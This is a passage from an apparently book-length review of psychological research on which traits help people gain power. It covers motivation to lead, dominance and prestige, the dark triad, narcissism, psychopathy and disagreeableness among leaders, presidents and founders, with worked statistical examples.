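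None of these grit studies measured ministers, chief executives or generals. Some of the West Point cadets might eventually become generals, since the academy trains about one in six of the officers the US Army commissions each year, and they answered the questions before their careers began. Even then, staying in the army would be only a partial measure of success, because many ambitious officers leave to seek power in business or politics.

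Giving the questionnaire to people who already hold high office would be quicker but much less informative. One perseverance item is about having achieved a goal that took years of work, and almost any prime minister could truthfully agree with it. A defeated rival who had worked as hard for as long might have to disagree, and would then get a lower grit score because they lost.

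## From 2001: dominance and the wish to lead

In *Toward a theory of individual differences and leadership*, Chan and Drasgow (2001) introduced a measure of whether a person wants to be in charge, which questionnaires on conscientiousness and grit do not cover. They called the trait motivation to lead, and argued that it affects whether people take on leadership training and roles, how hard they work at leading and how long they persist. Motivation to lead is an explicit motive, unlike the implicit need for power.

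In Chan and Drasgow's model, the motivation to lead has three forms. People with affective-identity motivation enjoy leading and see themselves as leaders, like a woman who loves chairing meetings. People with social-normative motivation feel a duty to lead, like an officer's son who believes he should never turn down a command. People with noncalculative motivation are willing to lead without weighing the personal disadvantages, like a parent who agrees to run the school fair without asking how many evenings it will take.

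The noncalculative form doesn't fit the pursuit of power well. Someone who wants high office for the salary or the contacts would score low on it because they are calculating, but they might campaign harder than anyone else.

Chan developed the measure in *Toward a Theory of Individual Differences and Leadership* (1999), the dissertation behind the article, with 1,594 military recruits and 274 junior college students in Singapore and 293 American college students. Motivation to lead was strongly related to two measures of leadership behavior, and it improved the prediction of that behavior after Chan had accounted for cognitive ability, values, personality and attitudes. This test was stricter than the usual tests of grit, but recruits and students have little power to gain. The Finnish army's leadership motivation scale, which resembles the affective-identity form, did predict which conscripts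 later ran for office.

### How ability and personality could work through motivation

Badura, Grijalva and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation to lead*, pooled 1,154 effect sizes from 100 studies. People who scored higher on any of the three forms of the motive were generally more likely to emerge as leaders and performed better once they led. The three forms were only modestly correlated and had different antecedents, so Badura and colleagues suggest treating them as separate motives instead of combining them into one score.

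A study in their appendix, *Effect Sizes for Relationships Involving MTL*, shows why. Among 200 managers whom Amah surveyed in 2018, enjoyment of leading correlated 0.54 with a sense of duty to lead, but the noncalculative form was almost unrelated to either (0.07 and 0.06). Managers who believed more in their own abilities scored higher on the noncalculative form (0.42) but slightly lower on enjoyment (−0.18), a difference that averaging the two scores would hide.

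Badura and colleagues also tested a path model, a set of regressions that follows an assumed chain of causes. At the start of the chain are gender, cognitive ability, the Big Five, past experience of leading and confidence in one's ability to lead. These affect the three forms of motivation, which in turn affect leadership. The part of a trait's effect that passes through a motive is a product:

indirect effect = effect of the trait on the motive × effect of the motive on leadership, with the trait held constant

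Badura and colleagues found that ability and personality predicted leadership partly through motivation. Suppose, for example, that extraversion has an effect of 0.40 on enjoyment of leading, and that enjoyment has an effect of 0.30 on becoming a leader. The indirect effect is then 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. If the total effect of extraversion is 0.30, motivation accounts for 40% of it, and the remaining 0.18 comes from something else, such as talking more in meetings.

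They also report that extraversion, conscientiousness and openness may have drawbacks that work through motivation. In the invented example, this would happen if extraverts also thought more about what a position would bring them. If extraversion had an effect of −0.20 on the noncalculative form, and that form had an effect of 0.20 on becoming a leader, this second path would contribute −0.04, reducing the indirect effect from 0.12 to 0.08.

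The model makes it harder to compare the effects of intelligence and motivation. A bright pupil may often get to run the school project, discover that she likes leading and look for more such roles. In a regression that includes both test scores and motivation, the estimated effect of motivation would then include success that began with ability. Researchers should therefore control for intelligence when they estimate what motivation adds, but should not control for motivation when they estimate the full effect of intelligence.

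A path model cannot establish the direction of the arrows, however, since people who have led a team successfully may come to enjoy leading.

### Seeming competent

Wanting to lead does not make other people follow, but trait dominance, meaning assertive and forceful behavior, could help. In 2009, Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that dominant people gain influence because they seem competent.

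Dice's *Does dominant equal competent* (2009) reports on 17 teams of four students who had 45 minutes to design either a mock environmental non-profit or a commercial website, with a $400 prize for the winning team. The students then rated one another's influence and competence. Those who acted more dominantly seemed more competent to their teammates, even when they were not.

A design task has no right answer, so Anderson and Kilduff also filmed groups competing to solve mathematics problems. They could then compare the impression each participant made with that person's score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest*, Anderson says that the most dominant quarter of participants gave answers 63% of the time and the least dominant quarter 36% of the time, although the two quarters were equally competent.

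This difference could mislead a group. Suppose two members each get half of their answers right, but over 20 problems one offers 12.6 answers and the other 7.2. Their teammates will hear about six correct answers from the first and fewer than four from the second. Anyone who remembers the correct answers and forgets the mistakes will conclude that the first member is better at mathematics. A group that also recorded the mistakes would see that the two were equally accurate.

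Anderson and Kilduff did not randomly assign people to act dominantly, so a related trait such as confidence may have caused the effect. Either way, the result suggests that groups of strangers take readiness to speak as a sign of ability. An assertive person of average intelligence can then gain the influence the group meant to give its most intelligent member.

### Two routes to rank

Other researchers think that dominant people rise because others fear them. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) describes a long dispute over how people gain rank. In one account, groups give influence to skilled and generous members, and intimidation fails. In the other, people gain rank through threats and aggression, and skill matters much less.

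In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued that both routes exist. Dominance here means gaining rank by intimidation. It goes back to fights over food and mates among other animals, where the weaker party submits to avoid injury. People more often threaten to withhold something, such as a job. Prestige is rank that others grant freely, and in this theory it arose because humans learn by copying. Learners had to offer a skilled hunter deference in return for staying close to him. The same person can use both strategies. A schoolteacher may have dominance over pupils who fear punishment and prestige among those who admire her knowledge.

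Cheng and colleagues illustrate the two routes with Henry Ford II and the investor Warren Buffett. Ford humiliated his employees and reminded those who contradicted him that his name was on the building, while other business leaders visit Buffett for advice. Ford is a questionable example of gaining rank because he was the founder's grandson, so his temper may show how a man in his position could behave more than how he got there.

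To test the theory, Cheng and colleagues put 191 Canadian students into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and its members would earn $5 each if their ranking scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another on eight statements measuring dominance, such as "I'm afraid of him/her", and eight measuring prestige, such as "I respect and admire him/her".

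Besides asking who had been influential, Cheng and colleagues calculated how close the group's ranking came to each member's own:

behavioral influence = −(sum over the 15 items of |own rank − group's rank|)

If a student ranked the flares tenth and the group ranked them sixth, that item adds 4 to the sum. Scores closer to zero mean more influence. The average was −38, a difference of about two and a half places per item. The table shows how dominance and prestige, as rated by group members, correlated with the outcomes.

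| Outcome | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Influence as rated by group members | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Influence as rated by two outside observers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Behavioral influence | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Liking by group members | −0.06 | 0.73 |

Dominance and prestige were uncorrelated (0.01), and each predicted influence with the other held constant. This contradicts both older accounts, each of which implies that one of the two does not lead to influence. Dominance was associated with higher perceived influence in 35 of the 36 groups, and prestige in 31.

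The two strategies had a much smaller effect on what the groups decided than on who seemed influential. Together, they explained 84% of the variance in perceived influence but only 12% of the variance in behavioral influence. Dominance had a correlation of 0.17 with behavioral influence, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.30. At 0.17, a student two standard deviations above the mean on dominance would end up about 4.5 points closer to the group's ranking than the average student, or 0.3 of a place per item. Part of the gap between perceived and behavioral influence probably arises because the same students rated both dominance and influence, and someone who talks a lot may score high on both. The behavioral measure also has a weakness, since it would count a silent student as influential if their private ranking happened to resemble the group's.

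There was also little fear in these groups. Dominance ratings averaged 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so even a student two standard deviations above the mean scored only about 4, the midpoint. Cheng and colleagues may therefore have measured something closer to Anderson and Kilduff's assertiveness than to intimidation.

Their second study supports the same conclusion. They fitted 59 other students with eye trackers and showed them six 20-second clips of three people from one of the groups. Viewers directed about two percentage points more of their glances at a person for each extra point of perceived dominance or prestige, even with speaking time and seating position held constant. But speaking time correlated 0.68 with perceived dominance and 0.35 with prestige. *Dominance and Prestige*, a review of this research, concludes that people with prestige gained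 influence through the substance of what they contributed, while dominant people apparently gained it by talking more and being more assertive. If so, fear isn't needed to explain much of the influence that dominant people gained in these groups.

### Wanting to dominate and succeeding at it

In earlier experiments, actors who behaved dominantly gained no influence when the others resisted them. Cheng and colleagues objected that the actors had posed no real threat, so they counted a person as dominant only if other members reported some fear. This definition makes sense for testing whether fear brings influence, but it leaves out everyone who tried to intimidate the group and failed. Someone deciding whether to use intimidation would need to know how often it fails.

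A study of motives comes closer to that question. Li, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Power motives, personality correlates, and leadership outcomes*, measured how much people wanted dominance, prestige and leadership, among 1,088 engineering students in project teams and 466 working adults. They used latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar combinations of scores, and found three profiles in both samples:

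| Profile | Dominance motive | Prestige and leadership motives |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-dominance | Very high | High |
| Prestigious leadership | Low | Moderately high |
| Weak social power motive | Low | Low |

People with the prestigious leadership profile were more likely to emerge as leaders than those with weak motives. Both groups had little wish to dominate, so the difference is evidence that wanting to lead and to earn respect helps. Testing whether a low wish to dominate also helps would require a comparison with the ultra-dominance profile.

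People with the ultra-dominance profile scored higher on narcissism and tended to see themselves as leaders, but their teammates did not find them more leader-like. *Who shall lead?* had similarly linked dominance to people's own sense of power. Ultra-dominant people also wanted to lead and to be respected, so their poor results are surprising if those motives help. The wish to dominate may have cancelled the benefit, perhaps because others noticed it. It may also be that people who score high on every motive in a questionnaire overrate themselves.

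These results are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' because the two teams measured different things. People who made others a little afraid had influence, but many who wanted to dominate may not have had that effect on others.

### Dominant people in positions of authority

Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, ran five studies with 1,366 people in total, mainly to find out whether powerful people are dishonest because of their power or because of the kind of people who seek it. Two of the studies compared employees in different positions, including people who already held power at work.

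Among 179 employees in Europe, the 65 supervisors at or above the middle of the hierarchy scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on dominance than the rest. Among 500 employees in a large European city, the 293 with a supervisory or leadership role scored 0.39 standard deviations higher. These differences are equivalent to correlations of about 0.15 and 0.19. A randomly chosen person with such a role would be more dominant than a randomly chosen person without one about six times in ten. Kim and Guinote also cite a study of the British civil service in which managers were more dominant than the general public, and senior managers more so than junior ones.

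Kim and Guinote conclude that dominant people are overrepresented "at the top", but 59% of the employees in their larger sample counted as having power, so most of the powerful employees were probably team leaders and middle managers. They also scored higher on prestige than the other employees, by 0.34 and 0.27 standard deviations. Prestige therefore distinguished them about as well as dominance did, as the theory of two routes predicts.

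The direction of causation is again uncertain, because employees rated themselves while already in their jobs. A quiet person who becomes a department head might start to agree with the dominance item "Others know it is better to let me have my way".

To separate the trait from the role, Kim and Guinote measured dominance in 141 students a week before randomly assigning them to be the manager or the assistant in a simulated art gallery. More dominant students liked being the manager more and being the assistant less, which supports the idea that dominant people seek power. But in another study, where people wrote about a time when they had or lacked power over someone, dominance had no significant effect on which memory they enjoyed.

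Dominant people were also somewhat more dishonest in all five studies, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.26. In one study, participants needed a total of 14 from five throws of a virtual die to qualify for better-paid work. The throws always totalled 12, but 35% of participants claimed to have reached 14. Cheating could help people rise where nobody checks, though the stakes here were small.

When Kim and Guinote held dominance and prestige constant, about five sixths of the link between power and rule-breaking remained. The coefficient for power fell from 0.121 to 0.103 in their study of Covid-19 rules and from 0.360 to 0.299 in their dice study. They argue that dominance explains why powerful people break rules more often, because the link was no longer significant with these controls. This overstates the change, since the p-values only moved from just below the usual threshold to just above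 it.

### From a 20-minute group to a career

Zeng, Cheng and Henrich argue in *Dominance in humans* that dominance still matters in human groups. Laboratory evidence supports this, but laboratory groups differ from ministries and large companies in almost every way.

People who have just met have little to judge one another by except how they talk, but as they work together they gradually learn who is right. Suppose a first impression counts as much as four later pieces of evidence. Its share of their judgment after n pieces is then 4/(4 + n), which is half after four pieces and 10% after 36. Seeming competent would therefore matter much less after a few years than after 20 minutes. Wood and Harms's findings on student organizations fit this, since assertive members had the most influence at any one time but cooperative members gained more over the following year.

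The evidence in politics is often poor, however. A minister's reform may take ten years to succeed or fail, and by then the minister has moved on. Someone promoted early for sounding confident can also get better assignments and build a real record of success, so a first impression may last even when colleagues are good judges.

Intimidation could work better in institutions than in the laboratory because managers control pay, promotion and dismissal. The students in Cheng and colleagues' groups had no such power over one another. Cheng and colleagues note that people often win institutional positions through skill and can then dominate others with the rewards and punishments that come with them. Someone might therefore rise through prestige and become domineering afterwards.

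A long career also gives victims of intimidation time to organize. If, for example, a manager's ordinary risk of being forced out is 2% a year and bullying colleagues raises it to 5%, the chance of lasting 20 years falls from 67% to 36%. The extra risk in any one hour would be far too small for an experiment to detect, and nobody has a reason to plan revenge in a group that breaks up after 20 minutes.

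Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that their results need testing in stable groups. They cite earlier research on university sports teams, which found that members saw both dominant and prestigious teammates as leaders. Such teams last much longer than laboratory groups, but an athlete usually cannot spend twenty years changing teams to become captain. Researchers who tested students and measured their power about 14 years later provide more useful evidence about careers.

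## From 2002: narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy among leaders

Many people believe that reaching the top takes ruthlessness. This is different from dominance or the wish to lead, since a forceful leader may also be honest and considerate. Psychologists often study ruthlessness more directly through narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, three traits that Paulhus and Williams (2002) grouped together in *The Dark Triad of personality*.

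Narcissists feel superior to others, expect special treatment and like to dominate. Machiavellians are cynical about people and manipulate them. People high in psychopathy are impulsive, seek thrills and feel little empathy or anxiety. Clinicians first described narcissism and psychopathy as disorders, but the dark triad covers milder forms that ordinary people have to varying degrees.

Paulhus and Williams gave 245 psychology students a questionnaire on each trait. The narcissism questionnaire has 40 pairs of statements, and people choose the one in each pair that fits them better, such as liking to be the center of attention or preferring to blend in with the crowd. For Machiavellianism, people rate their agreement with 20 statements that the psychologist Richard Christie based on Machiavelli's books. The psychopathy questionnaire has 31 statements, chosen because clinically diagnosed psychopaths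 answered them differently from other people.

These questionnaires rely on manipulative people to describe themselves honestly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) quotes a statement from the Machiavellianism scale that people should reveal their real reasons only when it is useful. Anyone who believes that has little reason to admit it in a job application. Paulhus and Williams's students answered anonymously, which reduces the problem.

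The three traits correlated between 0.25 and 0.50 with one another, so they overlap but are not interchangeable. The table shows their correlations with four of the Big Five.

| Trait | Agreeableness | Extraversion | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | −0.36 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.47 | −0.05 | −0.34 | 0.12 |
| Psychopathy | −0.25 | 0.34 | −0.24 | −0.34 |

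All three groups were disagreeable, meaning cold, quarrelsome and selfish, but they differed in other traits. Research on extraversion and conscientiousness suggests that narcissists should have the best chance of rising, because they are outgoing and about as diligent as other people. Machiavellians are less diligent than other people and no more outgoing.

Narcissism had a small positive correlation with intelligence, and the other two traits had none. But narcissists also overestimated their intelligence (0.24). Students also rated how familiar they were with 90 people, events and things, a fifth of which did not exist. Narcissists tended to claim familiarity whether or not the item was real (0.17). In a meeting where nobody checks, people could mistake such claims for knowledge, much as Anderson and Kilduff's groups mistook readiness to speak for competence.

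### Dark traits and behavior at work

O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 245 samples, totaling 43,907 people, from reports published between 1951 and 2011. They examined job performance and counterproductive behavior, such as theft, bullying and sabotage. The table shows the correlations, corrected for measurement error.

| Trait | Job performance | Counterproductive behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism | −0.03 | 0.43 |
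| Machiavellianism | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| Psychopathy | −0.10 | 0.07 |

Together, the traits explained only 1% of the variance in performance but 28% of the variance in counterproductive behavior. The second figure is probably too high. Narcissism and Machiavellianism correlated 0.30 with each other, so on their own they would explain:

R² = (0.43² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.20

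Adding psychopathy raises this to 28%, but only because its coefficient in the regression is negative, which would imply that psychopathic employees behave better than others who are equally narcissistic and Machiavellian. O'Boyle and colleagues think this is most likely a statistical artifact, which can arise when a weak predictor overlaps strongly with better ones.

The data also come mostly from people with little power. Of the 146 samples on work behavior, 60 came from law enforcement and only 11 from management. Narcissism was more negatively related to performance in jobs with authority, but O'Boyle and colleagues describe the effect as slight, and they counted police and prison officers as having authority. The standard measures may also miss the misconduct that matters in such jobs. They cover acts such as stealing or wasting time online, but a psychopathic police officer might instead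 provoke a suspect in order to use force.

Poor performance doesn't always prevent promotion. O'Boyle and colleagues describe Machiavellians as relatively successful in their careers, though their success tends to decline as organizations become more structured. If that is right, manipulation should help more in a party leadership contest than in a civil service with formal promotion rules.

Being willing to manipulate people is also different from being good at it. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that Machiavellians who are intelligent enough to foresee the consequences of their schemes may do very well. Such people would be rare. Paulhus and Williams found no relation between Machiavellianism and intelligence, and if the two are unrelated, only one person in a hundred is in the top tenth on both.

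### Narcissists become leaders more often than they lead well

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) distinguished becoming a leader from performing well as one. In 18 samples with 3,131 people, narcissism had a corrected correlation of 0.16 with leadership emergence. In 32 samples with 5,593 people, its correlation with leadership effectiveness was 0.03, not significantly different from zero.

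Most of the emergence data came from students, often in discussion groups without an appointed leader. The correlation was 0.18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.09 when they had known them longer. This difference could be due to chance, but it fits a study by Paulhus in which discussion groups met for several weeks. Members described narcissists as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but hostile, arrogant and cold by the end.

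Extraversion seems to explain why narcissists emerge as leaders. It correlated 0.55 with narcissism and, in an earlier meta-analysis, 0.33 with leadership emergence. The effect of narcissism with extraversion held constant is then:

(0.16 − 0.55 × 0.33) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ −0.03

So narcissists were no more likely to emerge as leaders than equally extraverted people who were not narcissistic. Narcissism and extraversion overlap partly because the questionnaires count enjoying attention and being good at influencing people as signs of narcissism. Adjusting for extraversion removes these outgoing qualities and leaves mostly entitlement and arrogance, which did not help people emerge as leaders.

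The link between narcissism and leadership effectiveness also depends on who rates the leader. Narcissism correlated 0.29 with leaders' ratings of their own effectiveness, but only 0.04 with their supervisors' ratings and 0.02 with their peers', so a researcher who relied on self-ratings would conclude that narcissists make better leaders.

Grijalva and colleagues suspected that the near-zero average hid a curve, with moderately narcissistic leaders doing best. In their view, a little narcissism mostly means self-confidence, while the highest scorers also exploit people and show off. They tested this in six samples totaling 1,713 working adults, all from the testing company Hogan Assessment Systems, which employed one of the researchers. All six curves bent downward at high levels of narcissism, though only two of the bends were statistically significant. If there were no curve, the chance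 of all six bending downward would be 1 in 64.

The curve is worth taking seriously, but it is too weak to be much help in deciding whom to hire or reject for a leadership position. The average correlation for the curved part was −0.06, which corresponds to less than half a percent of the variance in effectiveness.

Chief executives seldom take personality tests, so some researchers estimate their narcissism from the size of their photograph in the annual report, or from their pay relative to the next-highest-paid executive. These estimates had no overall relation to effectiveness. They would also be of little use for explaining who becomes chief executive, because a powerful chief executive can demand a large photograph and a high salary, whatever their personality was before they got the job.

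Narcissistic leaders can still do harm. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a meta-analysis from Virginia Tech, pooled 24 samples with 5,498 people. Leaders' narcissism had a corrected correlation of 0.44 with destructive leadership, which includes abusing subordinates. If both follow a bell curve, about 65% of leaders with above-average narcissism are more destructive than average, compared with 35% of the rest.

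The correlation was stronger when followers rated both their leader's narcissism and the leader's behavior. Someone whose boss humiliates them may well describe the boss as arrogant and selfish too, which would produce a correlation even if leaders' narcissism and behavior were unrelated. Followers' own narcissism also correlated weakly with destructive leadership (0.13), perhaps because narcissistic followers provoke their bosses or judge them more harshly.

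Narcissistic leaders can be more destructive but no less effective. One possible reason is that supervisors supplied many of the effectiveness ratings, and a supervisor may see good sales figures without hearing how a manager treats the staff. But the subordinates in Grijalva and colleagues' samples also rated narcissistic leaders as slightly more effective than others (0.12), so supervisors' lack of information can't be the whole explanation.

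### Psychopathy and promotion

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) is a meta-analysis of psychopathic tendencies and leadership that covered 92 independent samples, according to Medical Brief. People with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and slightly less effective once they led.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms conclude that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath. They are more worried that organizations do not screen out people with psychopathic tendencies, at least among men. If they did, such people would be clearly less likely to become leaders. Landay and Harms write that women are penalized for behaving in stereotypically male ways, so copying a ruthless male executive could be especially unwise for a woman.

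A total psychopathy score may combine qualities with opposite effects. Medical Brief describes psychopathy as a mixture of boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Boldness could help someone make a hard decision or speak to a hostile crowd, while disinhibition could lead the same person to insult an ally or steal from the company.

PsyPost's *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* describes another meta-analysis that supports this distinction. It found that psychopathy was largely harmful at work, with most of the harm coming from secondary psychopathy, the impulsive and antisocial side of the trait, and less from primary psychopathy, which is closer to coldness and fearlessness. The effects also varied with people's level in the hierarchy. People who reach senior positions despite psychopathic tendencies may be those who can control their impulses,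 as O'Boyle and colleagues also suggest.

### Students followed for about 14 years

Most of these studies measured personality and leadership at about the same time. In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) instead measured disagreeableness, the one Big Five trait that all three dark traits share, before people's careers began. They registered their analysis plans in advance.

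In the first study, business and undergraduate students at three American universities filled in a Big Five questionnaire between 1999 and 2008. In 2018, 457 of them reported how much influence they had over decisions at work, whether they could reward or punish subordinates, and their rank in the organization. The second study followed another 214 former students in the same way and also had 540 of their coworkers rate their influence and behavior. In both studies, the average time between the questionnaire and the follow-up was about 14 years.

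The table shows how well each trait predicted power with the other held constant. The figures are in standard deviations of power per standard deviation of the trait, with 95% margins of error in parentheses.

| Trait as a student | First study (457 people) | Second study (214 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |
| Disagreeableness | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15) |

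Extraversion had a clear effect. A person two standard deviations above the mean in extraversion would have about a 3% chance of reaching the top 1% in power.

Disagreeableness had no detectable effect, and moderately disagreeable people did no better than very nice or very nasty ones. The result was the same for men and women, in large and small organizations, and for people who changed jobs often or rarely. Disagreeableness gave no significant advantage even in organizations with a harsh, selfish culture.

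Disagreeableness could still have a small effect. Pooling the two estimates gives 0.04, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.11. If the true value were 0.11, a person two standard deviations above the mean would have about a 1.7% chance of reaching the top 1%, which is an advantage, but a much smaller one than the extravert's.

### How aggression and lack of generosity offset each other

In the second study, Anderson and colleagues examined four kinds of workplace behavior to find out why disagreeable people did no better or worse. The table shows how each correlated with power and with the traits measured about 14 years earlier.

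| Behavior at work | Power | Earlier extraversion | Earlier disagreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | 0.37 | −0.09 |
| Competent, such as being highly effective at the job | 0.45 | 0.28 | −0.11 |

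Extraverts did more of everything that went with power. Disagreeable people were more aggressive but less generous, and the two differences pulled in opposite directions. The size of each path is the effect of disagreeableness on a behavior multiplied by that behavior's relation to power:

through aggressive behavior: 0.22 × 0.52 ≈ 0.11

through communal behavior: −0.23 × 0.68 ≈ −0.16

The second number in each product is estimated with the other behavior held constant, which is why the figure for aggression, 0.52, is much larger than its simple correlation with power, 0.21. Aggressive people tend to be less generous, so the simple correlation understates the benefit of aggression. On these figures, someone who could intimidate rivals and still look after their colleagues would gain the most power, but disagreeable people seldom do both.

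This explanation is less certain than the finding that disagreeableness did not predict power. Anderson and colleagues measured behavior and power at the same time, in 2018, so they cannot show which came first. Power may have caused the behavior, since a manager who can dismiss people may become more intimidating, and one with a budget to spend may find it easier to be generous.

The participants also supplied the names of the coworkers who rated them. Most of these coworkers were peers, and only 17% reported directly to the participant. Someone who bullies subordinates and charms peers might therefore get quite good ratings.

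### Grades and the limits of the study

Anderson and colleagues also obtained the final university grades of 317 people in the first study, but grades did not predict power. The estimate was −0.10, with a margin of error from −0.21 to 0.01, so higher grades gave these graduates at most a tiny advantage.

This is weak evidence about intelligence. Grades correlated only 0.27 with SAT scores, partly because grades also depend on effort and choice of subject. The university had already selected its students on school grades and test scores, which narrows the range of ability among them. The result counts just as much against diligence, because students who work steadily should also earn better grades. Being good at the job did seem to matter, since competent behavior was one of the strongest correlates of power in the second study.

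Of the 1,558 people Anderson and colleagues reached for the first study, 32.5% answered. Respondents and non-respondents had the same personalities on average, but nobody knows whether they had similar careers. If disagreeable graduates who had lost their jobs were less willing to answer questions about their rank, the study would understate the harm of disagreeableness.

The results also provide little evidence about the very top. The participants were about 38 years old on average, too young for most high offices, and the top 1% of the combined sample is only seven people. Rank was also relative to each person's own organization, so the owner of a small firm with two levels counts as being at the very top, while someone on the eighth of ten levels in a company of 50,000 people ranks lower despite having far more influence.

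### Presidents and would-be candidates

Anderson says in Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings do not apply directly to electoral politics, where power works differently. He suspects that disagreeable politicians would have trouble keeping the alliances they need. But politicians also have to impress voters who never work with them. Most voters know a candidate about as well as students know someone they have just met, and narcissists make their best impression at that stage.

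To study American presidents, researchers have asked experts on each president's life to fill in a personality questionnaire about him. In 2012 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and his colleagues used such ratings to estimate psychopathic traits in the 42 presidents up to George W. Bush. They distinguished fearless dominance, which combines social boldness with calm under pressure, from impulsive and antisocial tendencies.

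In separate surveys, historians rated presidents with more fearless dominance higher on overall performance and on skills such as persuasion and handling crises. Most of these links remained when Lilienfeld and colleagues controlled for other traits, including the need for power. Impulsive and antisocial tendencies were generally unrelated to performance ratings, but presidents who had them were more likely to face impeachment resolutions and to tolerate unethical behavior by subordinates.

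In 2013 Ashley Watts, Lilienfeld and others used the same method to study narcissism. They separated grandiose narcissism, which is outgoing and self-assured, from vulnerable narcissism, which is insecure and easily hurt. Presidents with more grandiose narcissism received higher ratings for greatness and did better in the popular vote, but also faced more impeachment resolutions and behaved unethically more often. Vulnerable narcissism was not associated with higher greatness ratings.

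Both studies fit the research on ordinary leaders, because the parts of psychopathy and narcissism that were associated with success resemble confident extraversion. It is doubtful that fearless dominance is a dark trait, since a person who stays calm in a crisis and enjoys meeting strangers could be bold without being callous or dishonest.

These ratings come from people who know how each presidency turned out, as do the biographies that researchers used to measure presidents' charisma. With 42 presidents, a correlation has to exceed about 0.30 to be statistically significant.

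Both studies also mainly examine how presidents performed in office, not how they got there. Watts and colleagues found that presidents were more grandiose than the general public, which suggests narcissism may help people reach the presidency or encourage them to seek it. But a biographer's rating of a dead president may not be comparable with an ordinary person's answers to a questionnaire.

Surveys of political ambition avoid these problems by asking people who have not yet run. In 2017 the Canadian researchers Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers linked dark traits to an interest in running for office, and the Susquehanna University survey found the same for Machiavellianism. If dark traits make people more likely to run, legislatures could contain a higher proportion of narcissists and Machiavellians than the public does, even if voters have no preference for them. However, many people who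 express interest never run, and narcissists may overestimate their chances as they do their intelligence.

### Why visible ruthless leaders prove little

Anderson and colleagues begin by observing that anyone can think of a bullying, arrogant person in power. Their results are consistent with this. If disagreeableness makes no difference to who rises, disagreeable people will reach the top as often as anyone else, so many of them will be in power.

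News coverage can make ruthlessness look like an advantage. Suppose that a fifth of 10,000 managers are ruthless and that 1% of both the ruthless and the decent managers become chief executives, giving 20 ruthless chief executives and 80 decent ones. If journalists write about half of the ruthless ones, because tantrums and lawsuits make good stories, but only a tenth of the decent ones, the public will read about ten ruthless chief executives and eight decent ones, even though ruthlessness did not improve anyone's chance of promotion.

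Anderson and colleagues point out that power can also make people ruthless after they get it. If a quarter of the 80 decent chief executives became ruthless in office, the total number of ruthless ones would rise to 40, and the press would report on 20 of them and only six of the other 60. A reader could easily assume that the executives who became ruthless in office had got the job because they were ruthless.

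Comparing ruthless leaders with ruthless people who failed would help show whether ruthlessness contributes to success, but business magazines rarely cover bullies whose colleagues forced them out early in their careers. Comparing ruthless leaders with kind people who are equally extraverted and competent would also help. A domineering founder who is also energetic, persuasive and good at the work may have succeeded because of those other qualities, despite a bad temper.

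The mistake can do harm because people imitate leaders they admire. Anderson and colleagues cite a journalist's worry that readers of Steve Jobs's biography would try to succeed by being as unpleasant as he was. Someone who copied only his rudeness would have the disadvantages of disagreeableness without the qualities that made people want to work with him.

Ruthlessness might still help people keep power once they have it. A leader who already controls appointments can dismiss rivals and may need fewer friends than someone on the way up. Anderson and colleagues measured power only once, so they leave this question open. To answer it, researchers would have to follow people who already hold high positions and record how long they keep them.

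## From 2004: the motives and persistence of founders

Founders are in charge of their companies from the first day, without needing a promotion or an election, but the position brings little power unless the company grows. As with politicians, the traits that lead people to try may differ from those that help them succeed.

Psychologists expected the need for achievement to matter more to founders than the need for power. In *The Achieving Society*, McClelland (1971) used the term to mean the desire to do something better, faster or with less effort, and complained that people misread it as a general desire to succeed. People with this motive like moderate risks and want to know how well they are doing. A small company suits them because its founder takes risks every week and can see the results in the accounts.

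### Eighteen companies near Boston

In the NASA-supported *Motivation of R&D Entrepreneurs*, Wainer and Rubin (1967) studied 18 small research and development companies in the Boston area, none more than ten years old. The founders, who still ran the companies, wrote stories about pictures, and coders at Harvard scored them for achievement, power and affiliation motives. Wainer and Rubin chose small firms because one person's motives could plausibly affect results there. They would have been surprised to find such a link at a company as large as General Motors.

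They predicted that performance would rise steadily with the founder's need for achievement, but the companies of founders with a moderate need did worst.

| Founder's need for achievement | Companies | Profit as a share of sales | Sales growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 9.7% | 76% |
| Moderate | 7 | −9.2% | 29% |
| Low | 6 | −6.6% | 45% |

The nine founders with a moderate need for power made an average profit of 3.2% of sales, while the nine with a very high or very low need lost 9.4%. Wainer and Rubin suggested that founders with a strong need for power were autocratic and those with a weak one gave too little direction, but they did not observe how any of the founders led.

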